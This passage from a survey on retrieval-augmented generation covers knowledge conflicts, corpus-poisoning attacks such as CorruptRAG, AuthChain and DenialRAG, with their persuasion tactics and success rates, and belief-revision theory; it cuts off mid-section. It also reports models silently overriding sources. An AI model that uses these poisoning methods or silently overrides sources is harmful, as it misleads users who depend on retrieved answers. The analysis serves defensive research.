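Training can teach a model to follow its documents, but the examples must be chosen carefully. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) warns that if a model can already answer most of its training examples from memory, training strengthens that reliance on memory and the model learns to ignore the context. The paper therefore adds ConFiQA, a dataset with passages that contradict known facts. Training rewards the passage's answer, so the model learns to follow retrieved text over its memory.

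*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) uses the same dataset to teach nearly the opposite lesson. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, rewards the true answer, whichever source it came from. The training works as follows:

1. The model answers each question several times without documents and several times with them.
2. Each answer earns a reward if it is correct.
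3. With the documents now in view, the method makes the no-document answers more likely if they earned more than the average, and less likely if they earned less.
4. It softens the penalty in the second case, so that the model doesn't give up on its memory just because the documents are usually better.

The table compares results for Qwen2.5-7B on questions that need several steps of reasoning. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, applied here only to answers the model wrote with documents in its context.

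| Method | Correct context | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 65.7% | 13.5% |
| GRPO | 77.6% | 26.9% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 75.1% | 43.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 beats prompting in both columns. It scores 2.5 points lower than GRPO on correct contexts and 17 points higher on wrong ones, so it is more accurate overall if more than about 13% of contexts are wrong. For Llama-3.1-8B, the threshold is about 24%. Many of the remaining errors occur because the model doesn't know the answer. Of the questions Qwen could answer from memory, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 89.6% correctly despite wrong contexts, though the figure was only 66.0% for simpler one-step questions.

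It's less clear whether the model learned to judge documents or to recognize the kind of false passage that ConFiQA contains. It still beat GRPO on wrong contexts when 99% of its training contexts were correct, so it hadn't simply learned how often documents are wrong, but it could have relied on stylistic cues. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) shows how easily models can learn such cues. When passages that contained the answer came from one dataset and passages that lacked it came from another, models learned to answer or abstain according to the dataset. Training on both kinds of passage for the same question usually gave better results.

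Conflict training may also transfer poorly. Pham Van and Tran retrained TCR, the method Ye, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Seeing through the Conflict*, and tested it on GRACE. It scored 17.0, while the unmodified model scored 27.5. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Pham Van and Tran had to repair the published code and generate some of the training data themselves, so the original version might have done better.

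Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call the goal of such training situated faithfulness, which means answering correctly whether the context is true or false. They score it by averaging a model's accuracy with true contexts and with false ones. A false context can't supply missing knowledge, so a model that answers 60% of questions correctly from memory can score at most (100% + 60%) / 2 = 80%.

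One training method has the model write two arguments about each conflict, one after being told which source is right and one after being told that the wrong source is right. It then trains the model to prefer the argument for the right source. This improved Llama-3-8B's results by 8.9% on average and helped on datasets the model wasn't trained on. Some of the false contexts were mistakes from Reddit posts, which are closer to what a search might return than passages made false by swapping a name.

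### Faithfulness to planted documents

A method that makes a model more faithful to its context also makes it more faithful to a planted document, unless the model learns when to distrust what it reads. To reveal this, a study has to measure two failure rates, which *HealthContradict* (2025) defines for medical questions:

- **Over-reliance on memory** is the share of the model's wrong closed-book answers that stay wrong when it receives a correct document.
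- **Vulnerability to misleading context** is the share of its right closed-book answers that become wrong when it receives an incorrect document.

Few studies of methods for changing a model's reliance on context report results both for cases where the context is right and for cases where the model's own knowledge is right. *Navigating Unreliable Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* notes that existing approaches typically assume that either the model or the context is reliable. Jiang et al., Huang et al., Pham Van et al. and Knowledgeable-R1 do report both. But none of the four reports testing the finished system against documents an attacker wrote specifically to defeat it, so their results probably overstate how well the systems would resist such an attack.

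Average accuracy can hide the problem even when a study measures both sides. Pham Van and Tran show that the expected score of any fixed method depends on r, the share of contexts that are right:

expected score = r × score on right contexts + (1 − r) × score on wrong contexts

If 99% of contexts are right, the figures for Qwen2.5-7B imply an accuracy of 77.1% for GRPO and 74.8% for Knowledgeable-R1, so a developer would choose GRPO. But an attacker concentrates on a few questions, and the share of correct contexts for those may be close to zero. GRPO would then answer 26.9% of them correctly and Knowledgeable-R1 43.9%, even if the planted documents were no more persuasive than the benchmark's.

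Pham Van and Tran address this by making r a setting. Their system estimates how likely each candidate answer is to be true, adjusts the estimates for the stated r, and abstains if no candidate exceeds 50%. When they set r to its true value on GRACE, the system beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points and never did significantly worse. Under attack, however, nobody knows the true r for the targeted question. On another benchmark, where 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the Llama version did worse than a method that never reads the document.

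Teaching a model to distrust documents has a drawback, because a model that silently overrides a document would mislead a user who asked only what the document says. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) reports that models do this when sources make false or harmful claims, that better models do it more, and that the behavior comes from post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training may not affect all models the same way, though. Fouilhé and colleagues found that it reduced reliance on memory by an average of 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3.

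Either error is harder to catch when a system doesn't mention the conflict. Pham Van and Tran's system can report both the answer in the supplied information and the model's own answer, with wording that reflects its confidence. A user can then see that the two answers differ, even if the system has picked the wrong one.

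## How do planted documents exploit the conflict?

Most experiments on planted documents assume an attacker who can add text to the database but can't change the system that reads it. Even so, many of the attacks succeed more than half the time.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Zou and colleagues set out an attacker model that most later papers share. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds texts to the database so that the system will give that answer. The attacker can't read the database's other texts or inspect the language model. Papers differ on three further points:

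- **The retriever.** A black-box attacker has no access to it. A white-box attacker has its weights and can adjust a text until it scores highly, which is realistic when the developer uses a public retriever.
- **The right answer.** PoisonedRAG, the attack Zou and colleagues introduced, needs only the question and the wanted answer. Some later attacks also use the correct answer, which is usually easy to look up.
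- **The number of texts.** PoisonedRAG adds five per question. Most later attacks add one, because extra texts take more work to place and are easier to detect.

In all these tests, the attacker controls only the text and can raise its rank only by making it match the question better. The attacker can't change a label that the system attaches, such as a web address, but can still claim in the text that it comes from any source.

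### Getting retrieved and being believed

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions for a successful attack. Under the retrieval condition, the retriever must return the planted text among its top k. Under the generation condition, the model must give the wanted answer after reading it. Roughly:

attack success rate ≈ P(retrieved) × P(wanted answer, if retrieved)

The two conditions can conflict. A text that closely matches a question may give the model no reason to accept the wrong answer, and a persuasive text may match the question too loosely to reach the model.

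Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested planted passages on a standard RAG system running on GPT-5-mini. Ordinary false passages, not written to suit the retriever, reached the model on about 61.5% of questions and produced the attacker's intended answer on 52.1% of those. The overall success rate was 32.8%, slightly above the 32.0% obtained by multiplying these two rates, because the system sometimes gave the intended answer when the planted passage had not reached the model. Texts from CorruptRAG, a purpose-built attack, reached the model almost every time and succeeded on 83.0% of questions.

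### From five planted texts to one

In 2024, PoisonedRAG achieved a 97% success rate on Natural Questions by planting five texts per question in a database of 2,681,468. This is better evidence that planted texts get retrieved than that they persuade the model, because the system retrieved only five texts per question. The attacker's five could therefore fill the whole context, leaving only the model's memory to contradict them.

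*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* tested PoisonedRAG with one planted text instead of five, and the attack succeeded 52% to 69% of the time on four OpenAI models. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) measured a success rate of 48.2% on Llama-2-7B when a judge model had to confirm that the reply endorsed the wrong answer, and 64.3% when the reply only had to contain that answer.

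Later attacks were designed to work with a single planted text. The table shows their results on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, AuthChain from *One Shot Dominance* (2025), and the last two from *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) and from Qian.

| Attack | General approach | Models tested | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG | Presents the right answer as out of date | Four, GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o | 85–97% |
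| AuthChain | Covers every part of the question and claims official backing | Six, GPT-3.5 to DeepSeek-V3 | 74–81% |
| DenialRAG | Names the right answer and explains it away | Eight, Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5 | 44–89% |
| SilentRetrieval | Tunes fluent text to suit the retriever | Four, including Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49–58% |

These rates can't be used to rank the attacks, because the questions, models and scoring differ. Even against the same model, GPT-4o, one version of CorruptRAG succeeded 85% of the time in its original paper but 44% in Zhurekbay and colleagues' test, although both used one planted text and five retrieved texts. The second test used only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack, which may explain part of the gap.

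SilentRetrieval has a lower success rate but is harder to spot. Qian asked ten people with research experience in language processing to rate how suspicious documents looked. They flagged 14.7% of SilentRetrieval's texts, 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's and 7.3% of ordinary ones. The attack needs access to a retriever's weights, but the texts also worked on five retrievers it hadn't been tuned for, with an average success rate of 39.3%.

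The AuthChain attack shows that a planted document can mislead a model even when correct documents outnumber it. *One Shot Dominance* tested GPT models on 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, giving them a mix of correct and planted documents. With three correct documents for every planted one, a planted document that only changed the answer fooled GPT-4o 2.5% of the time. Adding claims of authority raised this to 46.1%.

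In the rough scoring formula from the section on models' habits, a planted document worth more than 2.5 ordinary ones wins all three cases of the ten-document example. On nearly half of these questions, planted documents outweighed three times as many correct ones plus any weight the model gave its memory. An attacker can therefore give planted documents enough weight to win, at least against a 2024 model.

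### Why it helps to explain away the right answer

A planted document can weaken all the evidence for the right answer at once by explaining why other sources would give that answer even if it were false, whereas merely asserting a different answer leaves that evidence intact.

Suppose three honest documents name A and one planted document names B. An honest document names A with probability 0.9 if A is right and 0.1 if B is right. If the three are independent, they favor A by (0.9 / 0.1)³ = 729 to 1. Now suppose the planted document adds that A was correct until recently and that most pages are out of date. If that were true, an honest document might name A with probability 0.8 even though B was right. The same three documents would then favor A by only (0.9 / 0.8)³, or about 1.4 to 1. The claim would also explain why the model remembers A, since a model trained before the change would remember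 A whether or not it was still correct.

The experiments don't establish that models reason like this, though a careful reader who believed the story would. In case 2 of the ten-document example the story is true, so a system that rejected every document of this kind would also reject honest corrections.

Several results fit the explanation. When *Practical Poisoning Attacks* tested a defense that adds correct texts to the context, PoisonedRAG's success rate with one planted text fell from 69% to 14%, while CorruptRAG's fell only from 95–97% to about 80%. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, added correct texts to the database instead. Their retrieval scores imply that about two of the five texts the model read were planted under each attack, but CorruptRAG succeeded 50% of the time and PoisonedRAG 11%.

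Zhurekbay and colleagues tested the idea most directly with DenialRAG, an attack whose planted text names the right answer and rejects it. Earlier attackers had mostly avoided naming the right answer, presumably so as not to remind the model of it. DenialRAG succeeded on 79.0% of Natural Questions items, averaged over four models. Success fell to 70.8% when the text rejected the right answer without naming it, and to 58.5% when it only asserted the wrong one. These changes may also have affected how often the retriever returned the text, so persuasion may not explain the whole drop.

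### How the system's design changes the odds

Korn's main experiment, from May 2026, compared four ways of building a RAG system. All four used GPT-5-mini and the same 921 questions, with one planted document per question:

- **Standard RAG** retrieves ten passages and answers in one step.
- **Agentic RAG** lets the model run its own searches until it decides it has enough evidence.
- **Debate** gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies discuss their answers, and a final step combines them.
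- **Recursive processing** collects whole articles on the topic, typically about 2,600 passages. The model writes code to search and compare them, and calls itself on parts of the text.

The attack columns below cover only questions that the design answered correctly without an attack and for which it retrieved the planted text.

| Design | Accuracy without attack | Success of ordinary false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
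|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Agentic RAG nearly halved CorruptRAG's success rate, probably because its searches found more passages that supported the right answer. The median response time rose from 6.4 to 11.0 seconds. But CorruptRAG still succeeded almost three times as often as an ordinary false passage, so the extra searching protected the model much better against a plain error than against a text that explained the disagreement away. The agentic system repeated the attack's characteristic terms in 63% of its wrong answers, compared with 34% for standard RAG.

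In the debate system, CorruptRAG's wording gave it almost no advantage over an ordinary false passage, possibly because the final step uses only the copies' answers, not the planted text. A major drawback is that the system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of questions even with no attack. Korn's version also performed well below the original debate system, so these results may not represent the approach fairly.

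Recursive processing resisted planted documents best but took a median of 79.5 seconds. With this method, the planted document was one of thousands of passages instead of one of ten, so the effects of dilution and better reasoning can't be separated in this experiment.

Zhang and colleagues found that attacks written for standard RAG also worked on many more elaborate designs. The attacks were much less effective against systems that retrieve documents only when the model seems to need them. These systems avoid some planted documents by relying on the model's memory, but that would not help in case 2, where the memory is out of date.

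### Whether newer models resist better

Newer models resist some attacks better but not others. The table averages Zhurekbay and colleagues' results over three datasets, with 100 questions each. For comparison, the last row covers a planted instruction rather than a planted claim.

| Attack | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, one text | 67% | 34% | 54% | 41% |
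| AuthChain | 85% | 52% | 63% | 38% |
| DenialRAG | 90% | 52% | 69% | 40% |
| CorruptRAG | 77% | 46% | 84% | 79% |
| Planted instruction | 49% | 45% | 94% | 55% |

All five attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5.2 than against the older GPT-4o. GPT-5.5 resisted AuthChain and DenialRAG better than either of those models, but CorruptRAG still succeeded against it 79% of the time. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that when a document says the right answer is false, a strong model can check that claim against its memory, but it can't use its memory to tell whether the answer has since changed. This doesn't explain why GPT-4o resisted CorruptRAG better than the newer models did. Newer models may be more likely to accept that the world has changed since their training, but no experiment here tests that.

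The scoring may also overstate how often the newer models fail. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the wrong answer, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. In Korn's standard system, about 92% of replies to CorruptRAG contained the wrong answer, but only 83.0% gave it as the answer.

The model's developer may matter as much as its age. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models available in early 2025 and found that Anthropic's Claude was much more resistant than the others, especially to attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer. They don't identify the cause.

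### What the tests leave out

Many of these studies used only 100 questions per dataset. At a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so small differences between attacks or models mean little. Korn used 921 questions but tested only one model, and Qian used 3,452 but tested only older models.

The attacker also knows the question in advance. Rewording the question made little difference to AuthChain's success rate, but three rounds of related discussion beforehand lowered it against GPT-3.5 from 74–90% to 54–61%, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar drop in a system that rewrites each question using the earlier conversation, which changes what the retriever returns.

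The document pools also differ from the live web because they are fixed collections of passages that are certain to include the attacker's text. A search engine may never index a new page, or may rank it low because nothing links to it. A later section covers experiments on live research agents that test some of these obstacles.

The pools also contain few correct passages for each question. In the original Natural Questions database, most searches returned only one correct text among the top five. As Zhang and colleagues added more correct texts, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% and then 3%, and CorruptRAG's from 88% to 50% and then 20%. Much of this drop occurred because the correct texts pushed planted ones out of the top five search results. Success rates from the original database may therefore be a better guide to the data voids described earlier than to popular topics.

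In other respects the tests understate the danger. Korn's planted texts were not tailored to the design they attacked, and an attacker who knew the design could probably do better. Qian tested a tailored attack against a reranker, a second model that rescores the retrieved passages. The reranker cut SilentRetrieval's success rate from 57.5% to 46.8%, but optimizing the planted texts against it raised the rate to 51.2%. A defense that works against today's planted documents may therefore fail against ones written to defeat it, so some researchers look for certified robustness instead.

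## When should a single contradicting source change a belief?

To weigh ten documents, a system needs some way to judge how much weight one document deserves. Belief revision, the formal theory of how an agent should change its beliefs when it receives new information, starts with this simpler problem. In the standard version, the agent believes everything it reads, which is a poor policy when an attacker can supply false documents. Later versions let the agent reject new information, and probability theory offers a way to calculate how much one document should change the agent's beliefs.

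### The AGM postulates

The standard theory of belief change is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences and everything that follows logically from them. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) describes three ways the agent can change this set. Expansion adds a belief and removes nothing, contraction removes a belief, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it.

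Suppose an agent believes that A heads the agency and that the agency has only one head. It then reads a document that names B. Simply adding B would produce a contradiction, so the agent revises in two steps:

1. Contract. Remove enough old beliefs that the rest no longer imply that B is not the head.
2. Expand. Add the claim that B is the head, and everything that now follows.

In symbols, K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p, where K is the set of beliefs, p is the new information and ¬p is its denial.

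In the contraction step, the agent could give up either the belief about A or the belief that there is only one head. In AGM, the choice depends on entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how much the agent would lose by giving them up. An agent that is more sure the agency has only one head than that A is the head will give up the belief about A. Almeida and Casals note that AGM offers little guidance on where this ranking should come from.

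Six basic postulates set limits on any rational revision:

- **Closure.** The agent believes everything that follows from its new beliefs.
- **Success.** The agent believes the new information.
- **Inclusion.** The agent adds nothing beyond the new information and what follows from it together with the old beliefs.
- **Vacuity.** If the new information contradicts none of the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all.
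- **Consistency.** The new beliefs don't contradict each other, unless the new information contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality.** Two logically equivalent inputs have the same effect, however their authors word them.

Two supplementary postulates cover combined claims. Roughly, learning "p and q" should have the same effect as revising by p and then adding q, as long as q doesn't conflict with the revised beliefs.

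Language models don't satisfy these postulates. Du and colleagues found that models were more persuaded by the same false claim when it was worded formally, which violates Extensionality. But an attacker would gain most from an agent that obeyed Success, which requires accepting any new claim.

### Success and the last document

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) calls Success the most controversial of the six basic postulates. For example, suppose an agent revises its beliefs after reading each of the ten documents about the agency. If the tenth names B as its head, Success requires the agent to believe B. As long as the agent still believes that there is only one head, Consistency requires it to stop believing A. This happens even if the other nine documents and the agent's memory all favor A.

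A further postulate, which Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed for repeated revision, makes the earlier documents count for even less. If q contradicts p, then:

(K * p) * q = K * q

The agent ends up with the beliefs it would have had if it had never read p.

Whoever writes the last document therefore controls the answer. If the ten documents arrive in random order, the last one is a planted document with probability 0.3 in cases 1 and 2 and 0.6 in case 3. The expected attack success rate across the three cases is 40%, compared with one third for the majority rule. An attacker who can place a planted document last always succeeds. Yang and colleagues found that the first document had the most influence on models' summaries, but a rule that always favored the first document would have the same weakness.

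Treating all ten documents as one input doesn't solve the problem, because that input would contradict itself. Under Success and Closure, an agent that accepts a contradiction believes every sentence in the language. Combining conflicting sources requires a different theory, called belief merging.

AGM's defenders can reply that the theory was never meant for unchecked documents. It gives new information priority over old beliefs, which makes sense if the agent has already decided that the information is reliable. On this reading, the agent first decides whether to accept the document, and AGM describes how to revise its beliefs if it does.

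### Theories that let the agent refuse

Credibility-limited revision adds that first step. The agent has a set C of credible claims, and it revises only by claims in C:

- If p is in C, the new beliefs are K * p.
- If p is not in C, the agent keeps K unchanged.

In credibility-limited revision, an agent accepts an input only if it belongs to C, the set of inputs the agent considers credible. This replaces the Success postulate, which requires the agent to accept every input, with a weaker one that *Credibility-Limited Revision for Epistemic Spaces* (2024) calls relative success: the agent either accepts the input or keeps its prior beliefs. One way to define C is Makinson's screened revision, in which the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them.

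A claim can become credible when it comes with an explanation. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, give the example of someone who hears that their five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles. They might ignore this at first, but accept it on learning that the king visited a local school that day. Booth and Varzinczak develop revision rules under which a longer story can be credible even though one of its parts, heard alone, is not.

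That is reasonable for a person with honest relatives, but an attacker can also supply the explanation. CorruptRAG does this in a single document by presenting the right answer as out of date.

*System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (Garapa, Fermé and Reis, 2023) studies a version with a middle level. If a claim is highly credible, the agent accepts it. If the claim is somewhat credible, the agent doesn't accept it but gives up the beliefs that contradict it. If the claim is not credible, the agent's beliefs don't change. A somewhat credible document naming B would leave the agent with no belief about who heads the agency, so a system that followed this rule would abstain. With such a document, the attacker could stop the system from correctly answering A but couldn't make it answer B.

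Trust-sensitive revision looks at who is making the claim. In Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, a patient starts out believing that they are healthy and that the jewel in their necklace is a diamond. A doctor tells them that they have a throat infection and that the jewel is not a diamond. The patient should believe the doctor about the infection but not about the jewel. Hunter formalizes this as follows:

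1. List the possible states of the world. Here there are four, since the patient may be sick or healthy and the jewel may be real or fake.
2. For each source, group together the states that the agent doesn't trust it to tell apart. For the doctor, "sick, real" and "sick, fake" form one group, and "healthy, real" and "healthy, fake" form the other.
3. When the source makes a claim, keep every group that contains at least one state in which the claim is true.
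4. Among the states in those groups, believe the most plausible.

The doctor's statement is true only in the state "sick, fake". Step 3 therefore keeps "sick, fake" and "sick, real". The patient already believed the jewel was real, so the patient settles on "sick, real". If the agent trusts a source on nothing, all the states form one group and the agent's beliefs never change. If it trusts a source on everything, the rule is ordinary AGM revision.

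Suppose a system believes that A heads an agency, and a moving company's website lists a new address for the agency and names B as its head. The system might accept the address but not the change of head, because it trusts the company only about the address. If the government's staff directory named B, the same system could accept B.

The table shows where each theory leaves an agent that believes A and reads one document naming B.

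| Theory | What the agent must judge | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | Nothing | B |
| Credibility-limited revision | Is the claim credible? | B if yes, A if no |
| Two-level version | Is it highly credible, somewhat credible or not credible? | B, neither, or A |
| Trust-sensitive revision | Can this source tell who heads the agency? | B if yes, A if no |

The last three theories can give the right answer only if the agent judges the document correctly, and none of them includes a method for doing so. In *Source-Sensitive Belief Change* (Ebrahimi, 2017), a source can make an agent drop a belief only if the reliability of the input, which depends on both the claim and the source, exceeds the strength of the belief. Ebrahimi takes the reliabilities as given and explicitly leaves the problem of computing them to other fields.

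Trust in a source's expertise also doesn't protect against dishonesty. Hunter's model mainly covers what a source knows, and an attacker may know who heads the agency and still lie about it. Booth and Hunter (2018) show in *Trust as a Precursor to Belief Revision* that sources sometimes have an incentive to mislead an agent that follows the rule. A system would also have to identify the source without relying on the document's own description of it.

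Facts that change pose another difficulty. Researchers distinguish revision, where the agent learns something new about the world, from update, where the world itself has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one way to handle both, by attaching a time to each belief. "A headed the agency in 2024" and "B heads the agency now" don't contradict each other, so an agent with dated beliefs can accept the second and keep the first, as it should in case 2. But a CorruptRAG text naming B in case 1 has the same form, and it would pass any check that rejects only claims that contradict protected beliefs. The system therefore has to check the evidence for a change even when the claim is consistent with everything it knew.

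### Weighing a document with Bayes' rule

Under the theories above, an agent believes a claim, rejects it or suspends judgment. Bayes' rule lets one document shift a belief by degrees. For two possible answers, its odds form is:

new odds for B = old odds for B × P(document names B, if B is right) / P(document names B, if A is right)

The model in the ten-document example gives A a probability of 0.8, so the odds for B are 1/4. Suppose documents are right 70% of the time. A document that names B multiplies the odds for B by 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. The new odds are 7/12, which is a probability of 37%. The model should still answer A, though with less confidence. For a single document to make B the more likely answer, its source would have to be right more than 80% of the time.

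Now suppose that each document has a 0.3 probability of being planted, and that planted documents always name B. If B is right, a document names B with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79. If A is right, it names B with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. A document naming B now multiplies the odds of B by 0.79/0.51, or about 1.55, instead of 7/3, and raises the probability of B only to 28%. Even if honest documents were always right, the factor would be 1/0.3, and one document would raise the probability of B only to 45%. At this rate of planting, no single document of unknown origin should overturn a belief held with probability 0.8.

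Several documents can overturn the belief, but the number needed depends on how their errors are related. The table shows the probability of B after three documents have named it.

| Assumption about the three documents | Combined factor | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, none planted | (7/3)³ ≈ 12.7 | 76% |
| Copies of one source, not planted | 7/3 ≈ 2.3 | 37% |
| Each separately planted with probability 0.3 | 1.55³ ≈ 3.7 | 48% |
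| One attacker planted all three with probability 0.3, otherwise independent | about 1.7 | 30% |

The last row is closest to a real attack, since an attacker who plants one document can usually plant more. On this assumption, more agreement can be weaker evidence. If ten documents all named B, the probability that B is right would be only 21%. Even if B were right, ten honest sources that are each right 70% of the time would all name it less than 3% of the time, so an attack is the more likely explanation for the documents' agreement.

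Allowing for an attack can also backfire if the system is wrong about the attacker's aim. In case 2, seven honest documents name B and three planted ones name A. If the system treats the documents as independent and ignores the possibility of planting, it correctly favors B, with a probability of 88%. If it assumes that 30% of documents are planted and that these always name B, it discounts the honest documents, gives the planted ones full weight, and favors A with a probability of 70%. This result also depends on the model's 0.8 prior for A, which the calculation takes at face value even though A is out of date.

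### Double counting in language models

Two documents from one source are often only partly independent. For example, two newspapers may rely on the same press release but each do some checking of their own. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models give such reports the right weight.

The researchers generated 2,976 small worlds, each with a hidden fact that was 0 or 1. Two sources made three reports each, and every report had a 0.65 probability of being right. The researchers varied the dependence between reports from the same source, which is the correlation between one report being right and another being right. At a dependence of 0, the reports erred independently, and at 1 they were copies. The prompt included all of this and the prior probability, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability the model should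 give.

With low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in all but one or two of the 2,976 worlds. Two smaller models that ran without reasoning did much worse. GPT-6 Luna often just repeated the prior. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, as the table shows. Each weight is the number of independent reports that three agreeing reports from one source count as, and the error is the average squared distance from the exact probability.

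| Dependence | Correct weight | Haiku's weight | Haiku's error | Haiku's error when told to count each source once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 | 0.014 | 0.043 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 | 0.019 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 | 0.031 | 0.001 |

Haiku gave three copied reports almost as much weight as three independent ones. Similarly, Schuster and colleagues found that a repeated table swayed models almost as much when it came from the same user as when it came from a different one.

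A common remedy is to tell the model to count each source only once. In this study, the instruction was to use each source's earliest report and ignore the rest. This nearly eliminated Haiku's error on copies but tripled it on independent reports, because the model discarded good evidence. Opus and Sol also followed the instruction, and at a dependence of 0 their error rose from almost nothing to 0.044. A less strict note said that copies add nothing but different reports from one source may add something. It did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it helped Haiku much less with copies.

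The results show that Opus and Sol can do the arithmetic when the prompt contains every number they need. Real documents don't come with a stated correlation, and an attacker will try to hide that several of them have the same author. In a follow-up on 998 of the worlds, Shao and colleagues described the dependence in words and withheld the underlying parameters. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 worlds and Sol in 435, although both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Some of that drop was unavoidable, because the models no longer had the information needed for an exact answer.

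Haiku's and Luna's errors fit a broader pattern. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested several developers' models without reasoning, and none updated its probabilities accurately in either of two test environments.

### When a source loses its credibility

If an agent accepts a document and later learns that it was false or planted, it should stop counting the document as evidence and check whether its other evidence still supports the same answer.

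AGM represents this poorly because its belief sets don't record the reasons for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. Later, a reliable source tells them that Cleopatra did have a child. They should believe this without returning to the belief that she had a son and a daughter. But AGM contraction satisfies the Recovery postulate, so removing a belief and then adding it back restores every belief lost with it, including those about the son and the daughter. Some researchers therefore work with belief bases, which separate the beliefs an agent holds in their own right from those it derives from them. A retrieval system could do something similar by recording which documents support each answer.

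In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters respond when a statement supporting their answer is withdrawn. In the simplest task, a model had to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. After the model answered, the researchers withdrew the statement that gave one candidate priority and asked again. The answer should have stayed the same in the half of cases where that candidate also had the highest score, and changed in the rest.

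Before the withdrawal, the models chose correctly every time. Afterwards, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% of the time when it should have stayed the same. They often abandoned a candidate when the first reason for choosing it was withdrawn, even though the scores still supported the choice. The table adds results for bAbI, which tests tracking changes in a short story, and for two tests of logical inference, FOLIO and ProofWriter. The last column covers replies in which the model wrote a brief reason before answering.

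| Task | Accuracy before withdrawal | Answer should change | Answer should stay | Answer should stay, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate choice | 100% | 93.1% | 46.7% | 74.5% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 56.4% | 64.5% | 79.8% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 81.3% | 30.9% | 53.5% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 42.3% | 28.6% | 41.2% |

Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points across five of the models when the answer should have stayed the same. Fine-tuning on each task raised it by 32 to 53 points, but training on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the other three tasks. The models may therefore have learned the patterns of each task more than a general habit of rechecking evidence. Larger models that reason at length may do better than these.

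An attacker could exploit this weakness by planting an obvious fake that supports the right answer. If the system flagged the fake and told the model to disregard it, the model might drop the right answer too, even if seven genuine documents still supported it. Park and colleagues didn't test planted documents, but their models always had the withdrawn statement and their own earlier answer in context. A system can avoid this by deleting the suspect document and asking the question again in a fresh context.

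## How does belief merging combine many sources, and can they manipulate it?

Unlike belief revision, belief merging combines several sets of beliefs, which may contradict each other, without giving any of them priority. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) reviews the theory for equally reliable sources, which is a natural starting point when a system retrieves ten documents and knows nothing else about them. The order of the sources doesn't affect the result, so an attacker gains no advantage by placing a planted document last.

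### How a merging operator works

Belief merging describes disagreement in terms of possible worlds, each of which settles every yes-or-no fact in question. A source's base is its set of beliefs, which can be represented by the worlds the source allows. A document that names A as head of the agency allows only worlds in which A heads it, while one that names "either A or C" also allows worlds in which C does. The bases of all the sources form a profile, in which identical bases are counted separately. An integrity constraint is a statement that the merged result must satisfy, such as "the agency has exactly one head".

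A distance-based merging operator looks for the worlds closest to the profile as a whole:

1. Discard every world that violates the integrity constraint.
2. Measure the distance from each remaining world to each base, meaning to the nearest world that the base accepts.
3. Combine each world's distances into one score.
4. Keep the worlds with the lowest score. They make up the merged base, and if several tie, the result leaves open which is true.

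Two common ways to measure distance are Hamming distance, which counts the facts on which two worlds differ, and drastic distance, which is 0 if the worlds are the same and 1 otherwise. Drastic distance therefore treats a world that differs from a source's beliefs on one fact the same as a world that differs on many.

Two common ways to combine the distances are adding them up and leximax, which compares worlds by their largest distance, breaks ties by the second largest, and so on.

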